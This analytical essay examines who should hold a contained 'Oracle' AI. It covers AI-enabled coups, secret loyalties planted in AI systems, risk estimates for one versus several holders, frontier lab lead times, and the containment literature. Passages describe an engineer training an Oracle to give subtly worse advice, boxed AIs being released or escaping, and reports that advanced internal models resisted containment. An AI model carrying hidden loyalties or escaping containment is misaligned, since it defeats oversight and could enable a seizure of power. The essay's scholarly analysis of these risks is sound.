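An organisation with a large enough lead to stop every rival laboratory would also be able to stop political opponents, courts and elections. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought examine how a small group could use AI to take over a state. Coups have always needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, and have often failed because those people refused. AI could do their work and might not refuse.

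They describe three routes to a coup. The head of a company or government could make its AI workforce loyal to one person. Somebody could build a secret loyalty into AI systems that other people rely on. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI abilities that help with a coup, such as designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers.

A sole holder has exclusive access to its Oracle by definition. A contained Oracle cannot replace soldiers itself, but it could design drones that do, or tell its holder which officers would join a plot and what to promise them. The police reward Dai's Oracle for finding serious crimes, so a government would only have to make opposition a serious crime to use it to find its opponents. A secret loyalty would be dangerous even within one organisation. An engineer might train the Oracle to give subtly worse advice to everyone except the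 engineer's allies, and a holder with no other Oracle for comparison would be slow to notice.

The more likely a lone holder is to abuse its monopoly, the more this danger weakens the case for one. At an illustrative risk of 1% per holder per month, five holders run a 26% risk of catastrophe over six months and a lone holder runs 5.9%. If the lone holder would also make itself a permanent dictator with probability $d$, its total risk is $0.059+0.941d$, which is lower than 26% if $d$ is below about 21%. Over two years the risks without dictatorship are 70% and 21%, and the threshold for $d$ rises to about 62%. These figures count a permanent dictatorship as an existential catastrophe and ignore the chance that one of the five would also seize power. Somebody who trusts the likely first holder moderately well should therefore still prefer the monopoly if the monthly risk is as high as 1%. At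 0.1%, five holders run only a 3% risk over six months, and a monopoly is worse if $d$ is above about 2.4%.

Davidson and his colleagues recommend rules against using AI for coups, audits for secret loyalties, and sharing access to powerful systems among several groups. Sharing access need not conflict with the 2018 commenter's advice. One organisation could hold the only Oracle while a board, a legislature and a court could each see every question and ask their own. None of them could release the Oracle alone, so there would still be one holder, but that holder could not easily plot in secret.

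This arrangement would cause serious problems for a holder planning a pivotal act. To surprise its rivals, it would have to hide its plans, possibly even from its own government. Outsiders could not tell a secret project to disable the world's computers for everyone's benefit from preparation for a coup.

### Whether anyone could have six months

Today's leading models are the best guide to how long a developer stays ahead, although they are not contained Oracles. Their record suggests that a public lead of six months would be unusual.

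Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report October scores on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra share first place with 169 points, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon has 166, the same as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1 and Google released Argon to the public on October 13, so Google took six weeks to match Fable 5.1, or four counting Argon's limited release to partners.

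Models with published weights are further behind, but their releases matter more because each one creates many holders. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by how long ago a proprietary model first reached the same score as the open-weight model.

| Model with published weights | Days behind when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
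| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

All of these gaps are under six months, but the gap is wider in some fields. In cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart put the best open model six to seven months behind, though some of the scores come from only a few tests. If a powerful Oracle followed the general pattern, its holder would have two to six months before anyone with enough computers could run an equivalent.

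Raschka points out that public releases do not show when a company first had a model. If a laboratory uses a model privately for five months and a rival matches it two months after its release, the laboratory could have been the only one to have such a model for seven months. But if the rival was also keeping its best work private, the laboratory may never have been the sole holder. Mills reports, citing more than two dozen sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Neither company can therefore be sure that it leads.

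Employees at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some people see this as a solution because outsiders could still benefit through products for science, mathematics and business. The companies would hold the models and sell everyone else what they produce, much as with an Oracle. That would keep the strongest models from outsiders who might misuse them, but it would also give a few insiders the exclusive access that Davidson and his colleagues warn about. Keeping models internal is also not the same as containing them. Mills's sources said the most advanced models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and an Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

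A leader could also try to gain time by slowing down. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's model gives a median resulting delay to dangerous capabilities of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during those six weeks, so most of the progress is not lost.

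Another kind of pause causes longer delays. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for AI research. Lifland estimates that keeping to this wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. With waits of 60 to 90 days, the estimated delays rise to about two months for the first and three and a half to five months for the second. These waits slow the cycle in which each AI helps to build the next. A lone leader that adopted them would be using up its lead, because its rivals could keep the cycle running.

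Lifland and his colleagues think it will take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. They don't expect anyone to learn within a year or two how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence, even with AI doing much of the research. The American lead over China is far too short for that, so they want an international agreement. If they are right, six months alone with an Oracle would not be enough to finish the long path Dai described, so a sole holder would have to use the time to stop or delay everyone else.

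Dario Amodei does not describe that as Anthropic's aim. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he expects a sizable number of organisations to be able to build powerful AI, and denies that Anthropic's strategy is to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. He wants the company to set an example, expecting competition for staff and customers to push other companies to follow it, and he wants laws that would slow them all down. He admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. He insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first, which limits how much of its lead an American company could give up.

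More capable AI might make a short lead more valuable. If an Oracle let its holder do research ten times as fast, a two-month lead would be enough time to do what used to take twenty months. But the holder would still need time to check the results, build things and win people over, and much of that would take as long as it does now.

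## Whether the field agrees

The 2018 commenter said that everyone who had contributed anything useful on Oracles already thought it would be fatal for several organisations to hold a powerful one. Sotala doubted this because he had looked for that view in the literature and had not found it.

In his reply, Sotala named four works published between 2010 and 2016 that, as far as he could tell, discussed only whether containment was feasible and did not mention the danger. A reader might conclude that successful containment would be enough. Informal discussions also focused on feasibility. When a newcomer suggested boxing an AI, the standard answer was that nobody can box something smarter than themselves, and people then argued about whether intelligence is magic or how far to trust Yudkowsky's box experiments. Sotala could recall only his own papers discussing in detail why other people might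 let their AIs out.

The commenter revised the claim to cover people who had made "useful advances" in Oracle safety, a group that included Armstrong but, in the commenter's opinion, not Yampolskiy. They all believed, the commenter said, that the goal of a safe Oracle was to gain a decisive strategic advantage quickly and reach an aligned future from there. The commenter asked for clear counterexamples but admitted that the claim was hard to check, because no serious academic journal of the 2010s would have printed such a statement and people would have discussed it on their blogs or in private.

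Sotala did not look for any. He accepted that the commenter was better placed to know what these researchers thought, and said it was rather obvious to anyone who considered the question at all that containment was insufficient. He was therefore more frustrated that popular accounts still relied on the claim that nobody can box a superintelligence when a much more compelling argument was available. The commenter thought this was fair, but said researchers had a reason to keep quiet. If they announced that the only route to a good outcome was for an aligned project to seize a decisive advantage, they would sound too much like they were saying "trust us, you need to let us run the universe".

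The revision changed both the claim and who was said to believe it. The first version warned about several organisations holding an Oracle, while the second described what a safe Oracle is for. Someone could think that several holders would be fatal but hope for a treaty instead of a decisive advantage. Someone else could want a decisive advantage but think that five holders would probably avoid disaster. Even if every Oracle researcher had agreed with the second version, that would not have shown agreement with the first.

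### What the four works contain

The oldest of the four works Sotala cites is a 2010 paper by the philosopher David Chalmers on what would happen if AIs designed ever more intelligent AIs. It contains more about rivals and release than Sotala's description suggests.

Chalmers thinks an AI that answers questions and has no goals of its own might be less risky than an autonomous one, "at least if it is in the hands of a responsible controller". But he expects the approach to be unstable in the long run, because people will eventually build autonomous AIs, and he drops the subject there. Later he points out that the creators of a contained AI will presumably be able to connect it to the internet or give it a body if they choose, and that many of its benefits may depend on their doing so.

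Chalmers also reports asking cadets and staff at West Point whether the American government might try to prevent advanced AI. They agreed that it would not, because doing so would only make a foreign power more likely to develop it first. Chalmers concludes that an AI arms race is possible, and elsewhere he warns that commercial, intellectual and military competition may lead developers to ignore safety constraints. He also describes a "singularity bomb", an AI designed mainly to destroy the planet or a particular population.

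So Chalmers discusses more than containment, but he never argues that several contained AIs would be a disaster. He also largely leaves aside the practical problem of getting anyone to adopt his constraints. One passage even suggests that having several AIs could help. If a powerful AI badly wants to create still more powerful ones, he remarks, other AIs may be able to control it unless it is the first of its kind.

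Chalmers called a perfectly sealed virtual world for AIs "leakproof" and concluded that it was an unattainable ideal, because people have to observe an AI to get any use from it, and whatever they observe affects them. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) proposes a protocol for more secure confinement, but claims only that it might delay the harm while humanity benefits from the superintelligence. In a later essay, *The AI containment problem*, he calls long-term confinement unlikely and hopes to give researchers "a little more time" to find a permanent solution.

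This is much closer to the commenter's question about six months than to a belief that containment is sufficient, but the commenter asked what one holder could do with the time. With several holders, the time runs out when the first box fails. Suppose five organisations each have a box that lasts ten years on average and is equally likely to fail in any month. If the boxes fail independently, the first failure comes after two years on average.

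The history of the containment problem may help explain why writers on it paid so little attention to other holders. Yampolskiy traces it to the computer scientist Butler Lampson, who asked in 1973 how to run a program so that it could not leak data to anyone but its caller. Lampson's rules include isolating the program from all others and having a supervisor enforce the limits. His problem has one untrusted program and one supervisor who wants to confine it, and researchers kept the assumption of a willing supervisor when they replaced the program with a superintelligence.

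The third work is the 2012 paper on controlling Oracles by Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom. Sotala quoted its conclusion at length. It describes the search for control methods as generally discouraging, but calls the Oracle approach safer than building a general AI and ends by suggesting that people may survive the creation of superhuman AI. Sotala took this to mean that we might be safe if somebody solved the technical problems, which is a fair reading of the conclusion. However, the paper also discusses the balance of power and gives one reason why several powerful actors might fail to restrain each other.

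The last of the four, *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016), has a different purpose. It calls for a container in which developers can test an AGI before using it. An AGI that passes its tests presumably leaves the container, so release is the normal result of this plan.

Babcock and colleagues assume that AGI projects will compete. They object that "competitive AGI projects" would find earlier proposals too burdensome, and they grade containment as light, medium or heavy according to how much it burdens a project. Letting an AGI answer only a few multiple-choice questions is one burdensome measure, because it would work but make the system much less useful. They thought developers were unlikely to adopt more than light containment for the research of the time. They propose making better containers less burdensome so that more projects will use them. Someone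 who believed that several holders would end the world would be unlikely to propose only that, although Babcock and colleagues do not discuss what happens once several projects have AGIs that have passed their tests.

Nobody in the 2018 thread produced a passage from any of the four works that states the claim, and none of the passages above amounts to it. Sotala was right about that, but wrong to say that the works discuss only whether containment is possible.

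### Whether anyone could have printed it

The commenter explained the silence by saying that journals would not have published the view. That is plausible for one part of the view, but researchers did publish the rest.

In a 2015 paper in *Physica Scripta*, a physics journal associated with the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, Sotala and Yampolskiy argued that owners were likely to release their Oracles. They also wrote that AGIs might give "overwhelming military, economic, or political power" to the groups that control them, and that a new AGI could be cheap to copy and spread quickly. They set aside the misuse of that power to focus on accidents under well-meaning owners. In 2016, *AI & Society* published Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of racing teams, in which more teams usually mean more danger.

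Carl Shulman (2011), then at the Singularity Institute, had also written about competition between states. He observed that a lead in AI might give a state overwhelming military advantage, and that the resulting arms race could undermine attempts to restrict or slow the technology.

So researchers could publish warnings about rival developers under their own names. These papers don't include the next step in the argument, that one careful project should therefore build powerful AI first and use its lead to stop everyone else. Anyone who published that would have invited the suspicion the commenter described. Even so, MIRI had written down a similar plan in 2017, before the exchange.

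There is some direct evidence that people held back, though for another reason. In an essay on AI arms races, the Foundational Research Institute (2013) suggested that it might be better not to popularise the arms-race argument too openly, in case this accelerated the race. But the essay was itself public, and it has a section on whether to publicise AI arms races. A researcher with the same worry might well have told colleagues and written nothing. The worry has since become less common, or at least deters fewer people. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues, who include a former head of Google, argued openly that widespread AI hackers and virologists would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe.

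If secrecy explains the silence of Oracle researchers, then that silence is not evidence of whether they agree with the commenter. They would have published little about the idea if they had all privately agreed with it, or if it had never occurred to them. Choosing between these explanations requires something they wrote or said elsewhere.

The best such evidence is a 2012 public discussion between Dai and Armstrong on LessWrong, which neither the commenter nor Sotala mentioned. The commenter had expected to find these opinions in that kind of outlet. Armstrong, the one researcher the commenter named as useful, accepted that letting everyone have an Oracle would be a disaster. This supports the commenter's first version, at least for very wide ownership.

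The same discussion counts against the second version. Armstrong named several uses for an Oracle, such as helping people design an aligned AI, but did not include gaining a decisive advantage. He also wanted any project that would otherwise build a dangerous AI to build an Oracle instead, which could easily result in several Oracles.

Armstrong's published argument for Oracles fits the commenter's account just as badly. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, he sees an advantage in the fact that all sorts of groups, even neo-Nazis, would agree on what makes an Oracle safe. He doubts that anyone could persuade the world to back off from AI research. He mentions balancing powerful AIs or institutions against each other, but calls the idea underdeveloped. If he thought a second or third holder would doom everyone, the paper was the natural place to say so. He may have changed his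 mind by 2018, or he may have avoided the subject in print for the reason the commenter gave.

### Who counts as a useful contributor

Whether "without exception" is true depends on who is counted, and the commenter gave neither a list nor a rule for making one. If somebody had found an Oracle researcher who was relaxed about several organisations holding one, the commenter could have replied that a person who missed something so obvious had not contributed anything useful. The claim would then be true by definition and would give no information about the field.

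The exclusion of Yampolskiy shows the difficulty. Besides their joint work on chess advisers, he and Armstrong wrote a chapter on Oracles, *Security solutions for intelligent and complex systems*, which concludes that Oracles are not particularly safe but are still strictly safer than general AIs. If the chapter was a useful contribution, it is odd to count only one of its two authors. A defender of the commenter could answer that the chapter's summary repeats Armstrong's earlier paper almost word for word, and that Armstrong's real advance was the counterfactual Oracle. That is reasonable, but it needs a standard for usefulness that someone could apply without knowing what either man believed.

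Leaving Yampolskiy out helps the commenter only a little. It removes two of the works on Sotala's list that are awkward for the commenter, or at least one and a share of the other. But it also removes a co-author of the 2015 survey, one of the few academic papers to argue that owners would let their Oracles out.

The winners of Armstrong's contest are a fairer list, since he awarded the prizes in 2020 for ideas about Oracles and had no reason to consider who agreed with the 2018 comment. They included Dai, William_S, Hubinger and Christiano. Dai had plainly said that some owners would fail to contain their Oracles and others would deliberately release them. Hubinger and his colleagues later warned that predictive models could be dangerous even if every developer used them responsibly. But they also studied whether other laboratories would adopt their safer design, which suggests they did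 not think a second developer meant the end of the world.

The first version of the claim would be false if any contributor had thought about several organisations keeping Oracles for years and expected the world to have a good chance of surviving. It would also be false if any contributor had never considered the question, because the commenter said that all of them recognised the danger. A paper that leaves the subject out doesn't prove either case.

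Counterexamples to the second version are easier to find, because any researcher who wanted a safe Oracle for some other purpose counts. Armstrong in 2012 is one. So are Hubinger and his colleagues, who wanted predictors to do alignment research, although their work came five years after the comment. The commenter could reply that an aligned superintelligence would give its builders a decisive advantage whether they wanted it or not. But the revised claim would then mean little more than that Oracle researchers hope Oracles will help produce an aligned AI, which nobody in the thread disputed.

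### What private agreement would show

The commenter may have known things that never appeared in print. Sotala thought so, and a few conversations with the right people could be better evidence than many papers that avoid the subject. But it is hard to know that a group is unanimous. If one of ten useful contributors disagreed, somebody who knew the opinions of six, chosen at random, would have a 40% chance of missing the dissenter. In practice the six wouldn't be random, because people tend to know those who think as they do.

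Even real unanimity might be weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a researcher reaches the right answer on questions like this 70% of the time, and an outsider starts with no opinion. If ten researchers worked out the answer separately and all agreed, the odds that they were right would be about 4,800 to 1. If one worked it out and the other nine adopted that person's answer, the odds would be only 7 to 3.

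Oracle researchers probably fall between these extremes, nearer the second. Armstrong, Dai, Sotala, Christiano and Yudkowsky all wrote on LessWrong and had years to influence each other. Nobody had a powerful Oracle, so they also could not have corrected a shared mistake by experiment.

### Where individual authors stand

The table's second column gives each author's view of powerful AI held by several actors, and the third gives their view of one actor removing the danger alone. Armstrong, Dai, Sotala, Yudkowsky and Christiano had all written about Oracles or containment before the 2018 exchange, so any of them might be on the commenter's list.

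| Author | Several holders | One actor moving first |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong | A disaster if everyone has an Oracle | Not among the aims he gave in 2012 |
| Wei Dai | Some would lose control and others would free their AIs | Doubted that an Oracle would lead to an aligned AI in time |
| Sotala | Makes containment useless | Extremely risky |
| Yudkowsky | Fatal within a few years | Necessary |
| Critch | Dangerous | Opposed to planning it |
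| Christiano | No clear position | No clear position |
| Bengio | Users could do harm, but no claim about numbers | Not needed for his proposal |
| Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein | Probably safer than one dominant AI | Would stake everything on one AI's values |

Only Yudkowsky clearly accepts the strong reading, that having several holders makes catastrophe nearly certain. He writes about AGI in general, but his example of Facebook and the cautious developer applies to Oracles with little change. Like the commenter, he thinks the remedy is for the leader to act while few others can.

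In 2012, Dai expected misaligned AIs to follow the first Oracle quickly, though he was unsure how quickly. If they did, several holders could not last long. He also disagreed with the commenter about what to do, because he saw the danger of several holders as a reason not to create the first Oracle.

Armstrong, Sotala and Critch accept the weak reading, that the risk is unacceptably high. Armstrong's remark was about everyone having an Oracle, and it is compatible with thinking that three governments might manage for a decade. In 2018 Sotala called a perfect box at one laboratory "useless" if other people free their AIs, but it doesn't follow that they will all do so or that the result will always be fatal. In 2015 he and Yampolskiy had listed Oracles among the most promising proposals for the medium term. Critch, with Krueger, expects powerful AI to spread and thinks the spread could kill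 everyone, even without a single reckless decision. He wants many institutions to deal with this together.

Sotala and Critch are the hardest cases for the revised claim. Both take the danger of having many developers very seriously, but reject the idea that somebody should therefore race to take control. So a person can agree with the commenter's warning and still think the commenter's plan would make things worse.

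Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein come closest to rejecting the claim, since they argue that many powerful AIs would probably be safer for humanity than one. However, the AIs they discuss pursue their own goals, whereas an Oracle leaves decisions to its holder, so someone could accept their argument and still fear five companies with Oracles. They also do not recommend more AI projects.

Bengio does not discuss how many organisations should hold an Oracle. He accepts that people could misuse his Scientist AI, and he offers it partly as a guardrail for other developers' agents, so he expects other developers to exist, and his proposal does not require them to be few. Christiano's work on Oracles does not show his view on this either. Babcock and colleagues cite a 2010 post in which he proposed cryptographic boxes for unfriendly AI, but proposing a way to contain an AI does not imply a view on how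 many organisations should have one.

Of the five who had written about Oracles or containment by 2018, four thought it dangerous for Oracles or other powerful AIs to spread, and Christiano's view is unclear. Only Yudkowsky goes as far as the commenter, and he does so in a 2022 list about AGI in general. He wants the leader to stop everyone else, but he does not present this as the purpose of an Oracle. The commenter's report overstated what these researchers had written. It may have described their beliefs accurately, but the commenter offered no evidence that an outsider could check.

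### What surveys could add

No expert survey from 2023 to 2026 appears to have asked how the number of developers changes the risk from powerful AI, let alone from Oracles. Researchers' estimates of the overall risk don't show what they think about this either. Suppose one researcher thinks there is an 80% chance that a single organisation will control the first powerful AI and a 20% chance that several will. She puts the risk of extinction at 5% in the first case and 30% in the second, so her overall estimate is 10%. A colleague who thinks the number of organisations makes no difference might also answer 10%, so their disagreement wouldn't show up in a survey that asked only for the overall risk.

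A useful survey would first choose its experts, perhaps everyone who had published a design for an Oracle or a method of containment. Respondents would estimate the chance of existential catastrophe if one organisation held a system of a given ability for two years, and then if five did. They would need to answer separately what they thought a safe Oracle was for, since the commenter combined these two questions. The answers would also have to be anonymous, so that researchers who privately hoped one project would take control could admit it without seeming to want that control for themselves.
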